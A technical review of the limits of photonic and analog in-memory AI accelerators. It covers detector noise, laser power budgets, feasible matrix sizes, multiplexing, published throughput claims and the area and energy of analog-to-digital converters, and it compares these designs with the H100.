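Most fast receivers are in the dim regime. The random thermal motion of electrons in the amplifier and its resistors produces a noise current even in the dark. The 50-ohm receiver that Al-Qadasi and colleagues assume has thermal noise equivalent to about 1,000 electrons per cycle at 10 billion samples per second. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar figure for amplifiers.

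The 64-row mesh delivers 6,400 photons per cycle, with shot noise of 80 photons. Shot noise alone would allow about six bits, but thermal noise of 1,000 electrons reduces this to fewer than three. The 128-row mesh delivers 170 photons per cycle, too few to distinguish from the thermal noise.

Shot noise exceeds thermal noise only when the number of photons per readout is greater than the square of the thermal noise in electrons. *Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge* (2022) derives this threshold as kTC/q², where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, C the detector's capacitance and q the charge of an electron. The paper assumes a capacitance of 10 picofarads, which gives a threshold of 1.6 million photons. A detector with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad would lower the threshold to about 160 photons, but it would have to sit almost on top of its transistor, because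 a few micrometres of wire have that much capacitance on their own.

Another remedy is to add up many products on the detector before reading it. *Deep Learning with Coherent VCSEL Neural Networks* (2022) reports accumulating 784 products per readout, which reduced thermal noise by a factor of 28 (the square root of 784). Thermal noise still dominated at low power. Earlier work had reached the shot-noise limit by cooling the detector, but cooling uses energy.

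Increasing the laser power eventually stops improving precision, because fluctuations in the laser's brightness grow in proportion to the signal. With the laser noise that Al-Qadasi and colleagues assume (−140 dB/Hz), their formula levels off at about 6.6 bits for 10 billion samples per second. Cutting either the laser's noise power or the clock rate to a tenth would add about 1.7 bits. A slower clock also allows a larger array, but compute density falls in proportion to the clock rate.

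### Laser power and its ceiling

Lasers convert electricity into light inefficiently. Al-Qadasi and colleagues reported efficiencies of 1 to 10% for commercial continuous lasers in 2021 and about 12% for lasers bonded to silicon chips. At 10%, every milliwatt of light takes 10 mW of electricity. Tsakyridis and colleagues assume 20% in their estimates, which halves the laser's electrical power compared with 10%.

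The power available per wavelength is also limited. *SEPhIA* (2025), a design for a photonic network with very few lasers, cites a recent comb laser that produces many wavelengths at once, with 3.5 mW in each, and treats about 4 mW as the upper limit for current sources. Al-Qadasi and colleagues assume 10 mW in their budgets.

Silicon also limits how much optical power a chip can use. A single photon at 1,550 nm has too little energy for silicon to absorb, but in intense light silicon can absorb two at once. This frees electrons, which then absorb more light. The loss becomes serious at very roughly 100 mW in an ordinary silicon waveguide, and at lower power in rings, where light builds up as it circulates. Silicon nitride tolerates far more power, so designers can use it for the sections with the most intense light.

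The ceiling applies to the combined power of all the wavelengths in a waveguide, so 64 wavelengths sharing 100 mW get about 1.6 mW each. The usable budget is the range between this ceiling and the weakest signal the detector can read. *Photonic Networks-on-Chip Employing Multilevel Signaling* (2021) calls this range the most critical constraint on an optical link and notes that adding wavelengths within a fixed budget requires lower losses elsewhere.

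### How large an optical matrix can be

In 2021 Al-Qadasi and colleagues estimated that the largest feasible array is about 35×35 for a mesh of MZIs and 85×85 for microrings. Both figures are for only one-bit signals, at 10 billion samples per second and 10 mW of laser power. Microrings allow larger arrays because light passes most of them off resonance, losing about 0.01 dB at each.

Higher precision shrinks the array quickly. Their formulas for rings give the following maximum dimensions, with the weaker laser from *SEPhIA* for comparison.

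| Precision | 10 mW per wavelength | 4 mW per wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 85×85 | 44×44 |
| 2 bits | 52×52 | 24×24 |
| 3 bits | 29×29 | 13×13 |
| 4 bits | 15×15 | 6×6 |

Even the 85×85 figure is optimistic. It requires 850 mW of laser light in a single input waveguide, and the link budget omits nonlinear absorption. It also requires 85 separate wavelengths, but Al-Qadasi and colleagues count about 62 in a typical window.

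At four bits, the 15 wavelengths need 1.5 W of electricity for 4.5 TOPS, or 0.33 picojoules (pJ) per operation. An H100 uses 0.35 pJ per 8-bit operation for the whole GPU. Al-Qadasi and colleagues also compared complete optical MACs with 8-bit digital ones on a 28 nm process, without counting off-chip memory. At one to four bits, rings used 2.6 to 13 times as much energy as the digital MACs, and MZIs used 3.5 to 17.5 times as much. This weakens the case for photonics as a way around export controls, because a 28 nm line can make the digital circuits too. The optical designs had much lower latency, though.

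Optical amplifiers can restore some of the lost light. Al-Qadasi and colleagues calculated that with one amplifier in the path, a 4-bit array could reach 55×55 with MZIs or 94×94 with rings. But amplifiers also emit random light, so a path could hold at most one or two. They also use a lot of power. An experimental network that used amplifiers as its weights needed about 4.2 pJ per operation, 12 times as much as an H100. More sensitive detectors look more promising. In projections, avalanche photodiodes, which multiply each freed electron, could read signals about 10 dB weaker than ordinary detectors can.

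These estimates are five years old, but newer ones are similar. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025), a survey by dozens of research groups, includes a link-budget analysis in which 32×32 arrays are feasible at two to three bits. This analysis isn't independent confirmation, because several of the same researchers wrote it and it reuses much of the 2021 model.

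The roadmap also applies the analysis to published designs. Albireo starts with 15.7 dBm (37 mW) per wavelength, about nine times the upper limit in *SEPhIA*. Splitting loses 9.5 dB, and couplers, modulators and wavelength filters lose about another 17 dB. Only −11 dBm (0.08 mW) reaches the detector, which limits the output to four bits. Another design, Flumen, has a mesh of only 8×8 and reaches five bits.

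The laser power needed for four-bit precision depends on whether the four bits describe each input or the sum. The 2021 formulas require each input to be individually readable to that precision. Adding N such inputs produces a sum with up to log₂N more bits, but a neural network may work without them. If the designer discards the extra bits, the laser power can fall by as much as a factor of N. Tsakyridis and colleagues give an example with four 2-bit inputs, whose exact sum has four bits. If the output needs only two bits, a quarter of the light is enough.

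The full saving assumes that sums use the whole available range. When weights are both positive and negative, many products cancel and a typical sum is closer to √N times one product than to N times, so the real saving is probably smaller. Al-Qadasi and colleagues found that the saving increased the feasible size of MZI meshes only slightly, because exponential losses soon offset any gain.

### Why energy per MAC should fall

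The theoretical case for optics is still strong. Multiplying a vector by an N×N matrix takes N² MACs but only N inputs and N outputs. If most of the energy goes into producing the inputs and reading the outputs, the energy per MAC falls as 1/N.

Hamerly and colleagues proposed a design in which lenses spread beams carrying inputs and weights across a grid of detectors. Interference multiplies the inputs by the weights, and each detector accumulates the products over time. They simulated networks that recognise handwritten digits, with shot noise as the only noise source. Networks with layers of 100 neurons needed 5 to 10 photons per MAC to stay close to full accuracy, and those with layers of 1,000 needed 0.5 to 1. AlexNet, an image classifier, needed about 20.

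One photon carries about 0.13 attojoules (aJ), while digital accelerators at the time used about 1 pJ per MAC, nearly 8 million times as much. Less than one photon per MAC can be enough because a detector that sums 1,000 products still receives hundreds of photons.

This is a lower bound that assumes perfect detectors and includes only the energy of the light. A few hundred photons give too weak a signal to read over an amplifier with 1,000 electrons of noise. For a more practical 1,000×1,000 system, Hamerly and colleagues assume 0.1 pJ of light per detector, or about 780 photons per MAC. Their design also needs a separate light pulse for every weight. Each pulse uses at least 1 femtojoule (fJ), and possibly more than 1 pJ with its electronics, unless many inputs share it.

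Tsakyridis and colleagues derive a similar bound for matrices on a chip, including a 20% efficient laser:

laser energy per MAC = 3.85 aJ × (2^b − 1)² ÷ N

For eight bits and N = 128, the laser energy per MAC is about 2 fJ, compared with a reported 46 fJ for a digital 8-bit MAC. The division by N depends on discarding the extra bits of the sum. If the designer keeps them, the laser energy per MAC doesn't fall as the matrix grows.

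The bound also assumes that the matrix loses no light. If each device loses 0.1 dB, a 128-row mesh needs 363 times as much laser power, which raises the 2 fJ per MAC to about 710 fJ. This is almost exactly the total energy an H100 uses per MAC, and this figure still assumes a receiver without thermal noise. At that loss, energy per MAC reaches its minimum of about 31 fJ at N = 22 and rises for larger meshes. In general, the best N is about 2.2 divided by the loss per device in decibels, so 220 rows would be the best size only if each device lost about 0.01 dB.

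Tait (2021), in *Quantifying power use in silicon photonic neural networks*, uses conservation of energy to argue that the energy per MAC in very large matrices approaches a finite value rather than zero, for both meshes and rings. Some earlier estimates put the power of a mesh at 1 or 100 mW times N because they left out the heaters that hold the weights, whose power grows with N². Tait nevertheless expects photonic networks to compete with electronics once better devices are available.

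The limits on N apply to particular layouts, and some designs avoid the long chain of devices. Lightmatter's recent processor carries the inputs in light but applies the weights electrically, with resistors connected to the detectors (Zhu and colleagues), so electronic circuits do part of the multiplication. This design probably explains how its cores reach 128×128, well beyond the size that link budgets allow for a mesh.

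## Wavelength, time and free-space multiplexing

Beams of different wavelengths can pass through one optical device together without mixing. This sharing, called multiplexing, is the best argument that large devices need not mean low density.

Suppose an MZI holds one weight while 30 beams pass through it, each with its own wavelength and its own stream of inputs. If every stream carries 32 billion values per second (32 gigabaud, or Gbaud), the MZI performs 960 billion multiplications per second. Matching that rate would take 480 digital multipliers running at 2 GHz. Even a foundry's thermo-optic MZI, at 70,000 µm², would deliver 27 TOPS/mm², about 11 times the density of an H100.

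### Wavelengths and modes

*Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes FieldCore, a chip that holds a 4×4 matrix on 6.6 mm². It uses wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which puts several wavelengths in each waveguide, and sends each wavelength in two modes, which are different patterns of light across a slightly wider waveguide. The projected throughput is 69.12 TOPS, or about 10.5 TOPS/mm². The total matches 16 weights serving two modes and nine wavelengths at 120 Gbaud.

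Each weight has to act equally on all 18 channels, and in tests it nearly did, with precision varying by less than 0.7 bits across the wavelengths. A small test circuit with two weights kept more than 5 bits of precision at 120 Gbaud in both modes. FieldCore can also divide each wavelength into 100 radio-frequency subcarriers, but these don't add throughput. Sun and colleagues kept the total at 50 Gbaud when they went from one subcarrier to 100, so each ran at a hundredth of the speed.

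The 10.5 TOPS/mm² figure excludes most of the hardware. Every channel needs its own modulator at each input and detector at each output, so an N×N matrix with M channels needs N² weight devices, N×M modulators and N×M detectors. FieldCore therefore needs 72 fast modulators and 72 detectors for 16 weights, and all 144 are off-chip. Their share of the area becomes small only if both N and M are large, but optical losses usually limit N to a few dozen.

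In some designs, the wavelengths don't share weights. Kovaios, Roumpos and colleagues (2026), in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core*, built a crossbar with two inputs and four wavelengths, in which each wavelength has its own weight modulators. Using four wavelengths gives the same throughput as doubling both dimensions of the array and requires the same number of weight modulators. This lowers laser power but doesn't shrink the weight array. The chip delivers a nominal 0.96 TOPS on 2 mm², or 0.48 TOPS/mm², a fifth of the H100's density. That figure assumes the chip runs at 60 Gbaud, where it classified iris flowers with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 93.3% at 30 Gbaud or less and 96.7% in software.

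### Adding up over time

Time multiplexing saves more devices. A controller sends the weights one after another through a single modulator instead of storing each in its own device. For the inputs (5, 6) and the weights (2, 1), one modulator sends 5 and then 6 while another sends 2 and then 1. The detector receives a signal proportional to 10 and then one proportional to 6, and accumulates a charge proportional to 16.

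The extreme case is *120 GOPS Photonic Tensor Core in Thin-film Lithium Niobate* (2023), which sums 131,072 products with two modulators and one integrating receiver. This is very compact for such a long vector, but the device still performs only one MAC per cycle. *Integrated time-synthetic photonic processor with programmable network topology* (2026) instead sends pulses around a loop in separate time slots. All the pulses pass through the same coupler and modulators, which leaves fewer parts to calibrate, but they must pass through one at a time. Reusing devices over time therefore reduces a processor's area but does not increase its compute density.

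Spatial multiplexing, in which each beam also feeds many detectors, improves density. In a grid like the one in *TeMPO*, 2N modulators (N for each of two matrices) feed N² detectors, so the modulator count grows in proportion to N instead of N². A 256×256 grid needs 512 modulators, whereas a design that stores its weights needs 65,536. The detectors are small, and if they add up the products over time, the electronics read each one only once per sum.

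The drawback is data traffic, because memory has to supply 2N new numbers in every cycle. For a 256×256 grid at 20 Gbaud, with one byte per number, this comes to about 10 terabytes per second, roughly three times the bandwidth of an H100's external memory. A large on-chip memory could supply much of this, but it also takes up area.

### The homodyne processor

*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious grid of this kind. The grid puts on a chip a design that Hamerly and colleagues proposed in 2018 using lenses. Each unit combines two beams from the same laser on a pair of detectors, which is called homodyne detection. One detector receives the sum of the two amplitudes and the other the difference. Each detector's current is proportional to the square of the amplitude it receives, so amplitudes of 5 and 2 give currents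 proportional to 49 and 9. Subtracting them leaves 40, which is four times the product. The unit can also multiply negative numbers, because reversing a beam's phase reverses the sign of its amplitude.

The chip has 256×256 units, each smaller than 0.0064 mm², or about 80 µm on a side. The whole grid therefore fits in about 419 mm², about half the area of an H100 die. A separate thin-film lithium niobate chip carries 64 transmitters that encode the data. Zhou and colleagues report 6-bit accuracy across 256×100 units at 20 to 128 Gbaud, which they translate into 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS. They also report an efficiency of 330 TOPS/W.

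Dividing 1,000 TOPS by 419 mm² gives 2.4 TOPS/mm², which matches the H100. This figure is conservative in one respect, because the area includes all 65,536 units but only 25,600 of them contribute to the 1,000 TOPS. Those 25,600 units occupy 164 mm², so their density is 6.3 TOPS/mm² at 20 Gbaud and 40 TOPS/mm² at 128 Gbaud.

But these core-only figures all leave out the modulators, lasers, converters, memory and digital logic, most of which the H100's 2.4 TOPS/mm² includes. The modulators alone could cancel the advantage at 20 Gbaud. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a single homodyne unit whose modulators had electrodes 1.5 cm long. If such modulators sit 0.1 mm apart, the 512 that a full grid needs would cover 768 mm², nearly twice the area of the grid. Grid and modulators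 together would then deliver 2.2 TOPS/mm² at 20 Gbaud and 14 TOPS/mm² at 128 Gbaud, so the case for high density depends on running the entire system close to its top speed.

Three members of the team founded and hold equity in Opticore, which is commercialising the technology. According to *Opticore up to $14M in Funding* (2025), the company claims 25 times the computing density of leading GPUs. If the comparison is with the H100, that would be about 60 TOPS/mm², more than the grid alone provides at 128 Gbaud.

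### What ran at once

The 1,000 TOPS figure is a sum over units, not the measured speed of a whole grid running at once. Sending independent data to every row and column of a 256×100 grid would require 356 transmitters, and the system has 64. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026) therefore calls the figure a "total potential throughput". The largest parallel test ran 8×8 units at 120 Gbaud, which works out to about 15 TOPS, with up to 7 bits of accuracy.

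The wider test still matters because all 25,600 units worked. Yield is a common worry with large photonic arrays, but it doesn't look like the obstacle here. The processor also generated accurate text with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model. This is good evidence that a language model can tolerate the errors, but we can't infer much about speed from it.

Similar gaps are common in the field. In *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, Hugh Morison and colleagues checked which parts earlier experiments actually drove. Pappas and colleagues projected 262 TOPS for a 16-wavelength processor, but drove one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time, switching them from path to path. In *Hypermultiplexed Integrated-Photonics-based Tensor Optical Processor*, Ou, Xue and colleagues (2024) used seven lasers and seven modulators, but drove only one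 channel at full speed. Kovaios and colleagues used a signal generator with four outputs for a chip with ten modulators.

| Processor | Stated throughput | Driven at once with independent data | Throughput of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000–6,000 TOPS | 8×8 units at 120 Gbaud | 15 TOPS |
| Pappas and colleagues | 262 TOPS | one path at 32 Gbaud | 0.06 TOPS |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.98 TOPS | one channel at 10 Gbaud | 0.02 TOPS |
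| Kovaios and colleagues | 0.96 TOPS | at most four modulators at 60 Gbaud | 0.24 TOPS |

Adding up channels is reasonable if they don't affect one another. But crosstalk, shared amplifiers and heat show their full effect only when all the channels run at the same time.

### A power budget for the whole analog core

Morison and colleagues modelled those shared effects for a design that multiplexes in wavelength, space and time. N modulators each encode one row of weights on N wavelengths. A passive router then sends one wavelength from every row to each of its N outputs, and each output splits into S branches. On every branch, the light passes through a second modulator, which encodes the inputs. N receivers on that branch then accumulate the products. The design performs N²S MACs per cycle with only N + NS modulators.

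The number of wavelengths is limited by the usual band for optical communications, which is about 4 THz wide. Adding wavelengths narrows each channel, while faster signals need wider channels, so neighbouring channels eventually overlap. In the model, the number of channels times the symbol rate can't exceed about 1.1 THz for 4 bits or 0.79 THz for 8 bits. At 4 bits and 32 Gbaud, this allows about 33 wavelengths. In FieldCore's projection, this product is 1.08 THz in each mode, so if the same limit applies, it already uses all the available spectrum.

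Amplifier saturation constrained every one of the most efficient designs, while crosstalk between wavelengths caused at most 13% of the noise. The design needs amplifiers to work at scale because light loses 17 to 20 dB in the components, plus 10·log₁₀(NS) dB from splitting. An amplifier saturates at a fixed total output, which all the wavelengths share. The best one in the model draws 1.1 W and delivers 87 mW, or 2.7 mW for each of 32 wavelengths. Placing amplifiers further along the path eases this limit, but it takes more of them, and they add more noise because the signal reaching them is weaker.

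The model also includes the power of the lasers, modulators, drivers, receivers, converters and temperature control. These are the most efficient designs it found with lithium niobate modulators:

| Effective bits | Wavelengths (N) | Split (S) | Symbol rate | Throughput | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 34 Gbaud | 551 TOPS | 141 W | 3.9 TOPS/W |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 34 Gbaud | 242 TOPS | 95 W | 2.5 TOPS/W |
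| 4 | 35 | 2 | 25 Gbaud | 122 TOPS | 85 W | 1.4 TOPS/W |
| 6 | 45 | 2 | 4.9 Gbaud | 40 TOPS | 165 W | 0.24 TOPS/W |

An H100 reaches 2.8 TOPS/W with 8-bit integers. Its power rating includes memory, which the photonic figures exclude. NVIDIA's B300 reaches 12.3 TOPS/W in a 4-bit floating-point format, more than eight times the 4-bit photonic result.

Morison and colleagues don't calculate area, but the number of modulators gives a rough estimate. The 4-bit design has 105 modulators, which would cover 158 mm² at 1.5 mm² each. The density would therefore be at most 0.8 TOPS/mm² before counting the router, the amplifiers and 2,450 receivers.

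### Why the two estimates differ

The homodyne processor's 330 TOPS/W is about 85 times the best figure in the model. Part of the gap reflects real differences between the two designs. The homodyne grid uses a single wavelength, so it has no crosstalk between wavelengths, and Morison and colleagues acknowledge that their spectral limit does not apply to it. Morison and colleagues' design also multiplies by dimming the same beam twice, so only about a ninth of the detected power carries the product, while all of it contributes noise. Homodyne detection subtracts most of that background.

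Another part comes from assuming that the whole grid is busy. In the single-unit study, Zhou and colleagues estimated only 3 TOPS/W, because the digital-to-analog converters used nearly all the power, at 1 pJ per value. A full 256×256 grid performs 256 operations per converted value, which at 1 pJ would allow 256 TOPS/W, close to the claimed figure. The 8×8 test performed only eight operations per value, which by the same calculation would allow 8 TOPS/W.

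The two estimates also use different definitions of a bit. The single-unit study defines the number of bits as log₂(1/σ) + 1, where σ is the typical error relative to full scale. Its error of 4.0% at 128 Gbaud gives 5.6 bits, which it rounds to 6. Morison and colleagues instead use the number of bits an ideal digital converter with the same error would have, which is 1.79 lower, or about 3.9. If the large grid follows the single-unit study's definition, its 6 bits should be compared with the model's 4-bit row.

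Receiver power is probably the most important difference. At 20 Gbaud, 330 TOPS/W allows only 0.12 mW for each homodyne unit, including its share of the power used by the rest of the system. The model assigns about 4.5 mW to each receiver at that speed because it assumes an amplifier fast enough to follow every symbol. Such receivers would limit the homodyne grid to 9 TOPS/W, regardless of its optics. The single-unit tests used a slow detector that responds only to the accumulated total, which should need far less power. It is unclear whether 65,536 slow detectors, with their readout circuits, can stay near 0.1 mW each. Even 9 TOPS/W would be three times the H100's efficiency, though at lower precision.

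A full-scale test would settle most of this. It would need to drive all 512 rows and columns with independent data at 20 Gbaud or more and measure the error while every neighbouring unit is active, along with the total wall-plug power and the combined area of all the chips. An easier step is to adapt the model, since its code is public. Replacing the fast receivers with slow ones and the double dimming with homodyne detection would show how much of the gap remains when both designs are assessed on the same basis.

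### Free-space and diffractive systems

Other designs send the light off the chip through free space. Typically, lenses spread each input over one column of a panel of pixels, each pixel dims the light according to one weight, and more lenses gather each row onto a detector. Beams can cross freely, and the pixels are only a few micrometres wide. A panel of 1,000×1,000 pixels, each 8 µm wide, covers 64 mm². With inputs at 1 GHz, it would perform 2,000 TOPS, as much as an H100 on less than a tenth of the area.

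Area is misleading here, though, because the lenses need depth. With a 10 cm light path, the same panel takes up at least 6 cm³, not counting the mounts. It must also stay aligned, because a tilt of about 0.002 degrees shifts the light by half a pixel over 10 cm, which mixes neighbouring weights.

The weights are also slow to change. Liquid-crystal panels typically refresh no more than about 1,000 times per second. A model with 70 billion weights would fill a million-pixel panel 70,000 times, so one pass through the model would take 70 seconds at that rate. Large batches would spread this time over many inputs, but a chatbot that has to answer quickly can't wait for a large batch to accumulate.

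In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an analog optical computer that uses this layout, with tiny LEDs as inputs and analog electronics that feed each result back into the next round. The team projects 500 TOPS/W for larger versions, but the prototype holds only 256 weights. By contrast, a partner at one of the startup Lumai's backers describes the challenges of optical computing as already solved, in a quote published in Optics & Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing*.

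Diffractive systems replace the panel with a fixed mask. ACCEL, an image classifier that a team at Tsinghua University reported in 2023, combines such a mask with an analog electronic chip on a 180 nm process. Its designers report a throughput of 4,600 TOPS, more than that of two H100s. But the mask performs the same calculation on every image, so counting its work as operations makes it look more capable than it is. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), which tabulates the throughput of optical systems, notes that more than 99% of one entry's operations are attributed to the optics and that the entry is not a benchmark for general matrix multiplication.

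A newer Tsinghua design tries to make the weights programmable. Lightelligence's *Diffractive tensorized unit for million-TOPS general-purpose computing* (2026) presents it as a solution to two old problems of diffractive computing, fixed weights and limited scale. A million TOPS would equal about 500 H100s. But programmable weights need modulators and converters to set them, and much of the apparent density of fixed masks comes from having neither.

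## Area and power of analog-to-digital converters

Most network layers are larger than one array, so engineers divide each layer's matrix into tiles. Digital logic adds up the partial results, so analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) must first convert each column's current or charge to a binary number. In some designs, the ADCs take up many times more area than the arrays they read.

### How many bits a sum needs

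A sum needs more bits than the numbers that go into it. Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications*, give the usual rule for adding N products:

output bits = input bits + weight bits + log₂N

With 256 rows and 8-bit inputs and weights, representing the sum exactly takes 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 bits. The largest possible sum is 256 × 255 × 255, or about 16.6 million. If the signal spans one volt, neighbouring values are 60 nanovolts apart, far too close for a fast circuit to distinguish. With one-bit inputs and weights, the sum ranges from 0 to 256, one value more than 8 bits can represent. Doubling the number of rows adds one bit.

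### Types of converter

Four types of ADC are common in analog arrays.

| Type | How it works | Cost of one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Compares the signal with every level at once | Twice as many comparators |
| Successive approximation (SAR) | Halves the range of possible values at each step | One more step, and usually twice the capacitor area |
| Ramp | Sweeps a reference voltage upwards until it passes the signal | Twice the time |
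| Oscillator-based | Counts how often the current fills a small capacitor | Twice the time, or twice the counting rate |

An 8-bit flash converter needs 255 comparators, while a SAR converter uses one comparator eight times. Flash is therefore rare above a few bits. *Memory-Immersed Collaborative Digitization for Area-Efficient Compute-in-Memory Deep Learning* (2023) describes a 65 nm test chip that saves area by using a neighbouring memory array to generate the reference levels, but that array can't compute in the meantime. Some ramp converters also use memory cells, but *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) notes that the number of extra cells doubles with each added bit.

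IBM's analog chips use oscillator-based converters. One of its earlier designs counted a step every 300 picoseconds, so 8 bits took up to 77 nanoseconds and 12 bits would take 1.2 microseconds. The ADCs on the IBM chip described in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) return 12-bit numbers, but *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists that chip's read time as 133 nanoseconds. At 300 picoseconds per count, that allows only about 440 counts, or fewer than 9 bits, so the width of the output is a poor guide to the converter's precision.

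On the input side, digital-to-analog converters (DACs) can encode a number as a voltage or as the length of a pulse. The simplest driver switches a row on or off, sending one bit at a time. In Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, a 7-bit input takes a pulse of up to 127 nanoseconds. Sending the top four bits and the bottom three as separate pulses cuts this maximum to 22 nanoseconds (15 + 7). DACs usually take less area and power than analog-to-digital converters because they don't have to resolve a sum.

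### Energy per conversion

A common rule of thumb for ADC power is:

power = energy per level × 2^b × sampling rate

The 8-bit SAR converter modelled in *SimSkip* (2026) uses 1.93 pJ per conversion, or about 7.5 fJ for each of its 256 levels. At a billion samples per second it would draw 1.9 mW, and a 9-bit version would draw twice as much.

At high precision the cost rises faster, because thermal noise becomes the limit. Halving the noise voltage on a capacitor takes four times the capacitance, and therefore four times the energy to charge it. Gonugondla and colleagues combine the cheap and expensive regimes in one formula, which for a signal that fills the whole supply voltage is:

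energy per conversion = 0.1 pJ × b + 0.000001 pJ × 4^b

This gives 0.6 pJ at 6 bits, 0.87 pJ at 8 bits, 2.05 pJ at 10 bits and 18 pJ at 12 bits. The noise term becomes the larger of the two at about 10 bits. *Non-Volatile Memory Array Based Quantization- and Noise-Resilient LSTM Neural Networks* (2020) puts the start of the fourfold rise slightly lower, at 9 effective bits.

Signals in real arrays often use only part of the converter's voltage range. If a signal fills a quarter of the range, its levels are four times closer together, so an 8-bit conversion takes as much area and power as a 10-bit conversion of a full-range signal.

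### What a newer node changes

Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, fitted a model to a survey of ADCs published between 1997 and 2023:

area ∝ node × (sampling rate)^0.2 × (energy per conversion)^0.3

At the same speed and energy, moving from 65 nm to 28 nm shrinks an ADC's area by a factor of 2.3, compared with 5.4 for ideal scaling of a digital circuit. The fit behind this estimate is loose, with a correlation of 0.75, and published converters with the same specifications can differ by orders of magnitude.

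Energy depends even less on the node once noise is the limit. Khanna (2019), in lecture slides adapted from the Stanford engineer Boris Murmann, explains that smaller transistors are faster and take less energy to switch, but their lower supply voltage leaves a smaller signal. The two effects roughly cancel. A converter from the Belgian research centre imec shows the same pattern. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unveils 'Breakthrough' ADC architecture* (2024), the 16 nm version takes 42 billion 7-bit samples per second on 0.07 mm² and draws 96 mW, or 2.3 pJ per sample. A later 5 nm version reaches 175 billion samples per second on 0.063 mm². It is 4.6 times as dense, but still uses almost 2.2 pJ per sample. (It also runs four times as fast, which normally raises the energy, so the node may have helped more than this suggests.)

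*Trends in Low-Power, Digitally Assisted A/D Conversion* (Murmann, 2010) found that ADC conversion energy had halved every two years over twelve years. *Area scaling analysis of CMOS ADCs* (Verhelst and Murmann, 2012) concluded that converter area was still shrinking, contrary to common belief. *Considerations for Cost-Efficient Calibration of Scaled ADCs* (Verhelst, Alpman and Lakdawala) attributes gains beyond ordinary scaling to capacitor-based designs and digital error correction. A 28 nm designer can use much of that knowledge too.

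The analog array can lose accuracy on a newer node. In simulations by Gonugondla and colleagues, two of three designs needed more energy for the same accuracy at 11 nm and 7 nm than at 22 nm, because lower voltages reduced the signal range. An older node is therefore less of a disadvantage for these circuits than for digital logic.

### Sharing converters and slicing numbers

An ADC is much wider than a memory column, so several columns often share one. If 16 columns share an ADC, their conversions happen one after another, and throughput falls to a sixteenth unless the ADC runs faster.

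Running one ADC faster is often better than using several slower ones. In the area model, an ADC with 16 times the sampling rate is only 1.7 times as large, while 16 separate ADCs take 16 times the area. This holds as long as the energy per conversion stays the same, but that energy rises above a certain speed. Andrulis and colleagues found that the choice between 1 and 16 ADCs changed the product of an accelerator's energy and area by up to a factor of three. Faster accelerators did best with more ADCs.

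Slicing makes a very precise ADC unnecessary. The controller splits each weight into groups of bits stored in neighbouring columns, and sends each input a few bits at a time. Digital logic then shifts and adds the results, much as in long multiplication. With one-bit input slices and two-bit weight slices, an 8-bit multiplication takes eight cycles and four columns, so each full result needs 32 conversions.

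The next table applies the energy formula from Gonugondla and colleagues to a lossless sum over 256 rows with 8-bit inputs and weights. Each conversion covers 256 MACs, or 512 operations, on slices of those inputs and weights.

| Input slice | Weight slice | ADC bits | Conversions per result | ADC energy per 8-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 9 | 64 | 0.15 pJ |
| 1 bit | 2 bits | 10 | 32 | 0.13 pJ |
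| 2 bits | 2 bits | 12 | 16 | 0.56 pJ |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 | 4 | 34 pJ |
| 8 bits | 8 bits | 24 | 1 | 550,000 pJ |

Even the best option uses over a third of the 0.35 pJ per operation that an entire H100 uses. It also cuts the array's throughput to 1/32 of what it would be if each cell could do a full 8-bit multiplication every cycle.

Andrulis, Emer and Sze (2023), in *RAELLA*, calculate ADC energy as energy per conversion × conversions per MAC × MACs in the network ÷ the share of rows in use. Taller arrays and wider bit slices reduce the number of conversions, but they make each sum larger and so require a more precise ADC, which uses more energy per conversion. Taller arrays also lose more voltage along their wires.

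### Share of area and power in measured chips

ADCs account for up to 60% of the energy in the measured chips compared in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025). But the ADC takes only 3% of the area and 8% of the energy in the chip described in *A 65nm 8b-Activation 8b-Weight SRAM-Based Charge-Domain Computing-in-Memory Macro* (2022). In the chip described in *PICO-RAM* (2024), also built at 65 nm, ADCs take 4.6% of the area and the memory array takes 71%.

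By contrast, Andrulis and colleagues report that ADCs in simulated designs with denser memory can take 5 to 50 times as much area as the crossbars.

The difference comes mainly from the size of the memory cell, so a small ADC share can simply mean that the cells are large. The following shares come from a comparison of several measured chips by Narayanan and colleagues. The non-memory part includes ADCs, input drivers, control circuits and sometimes digital memory.

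| Memory type | Logic process | Memory area | Total area | Memory share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash | 14 nm | 0.25 mm² | 5 mm² | 5% |
| Resistive memory | 65 nm | 1.08 mm² | 16.5 mm² | 7% |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 95 mm² | 190 mm² | 50% |
| Phase-change memory, 64 cores | 14 nm | 34 mm² | 40.7 mm² | 84% |

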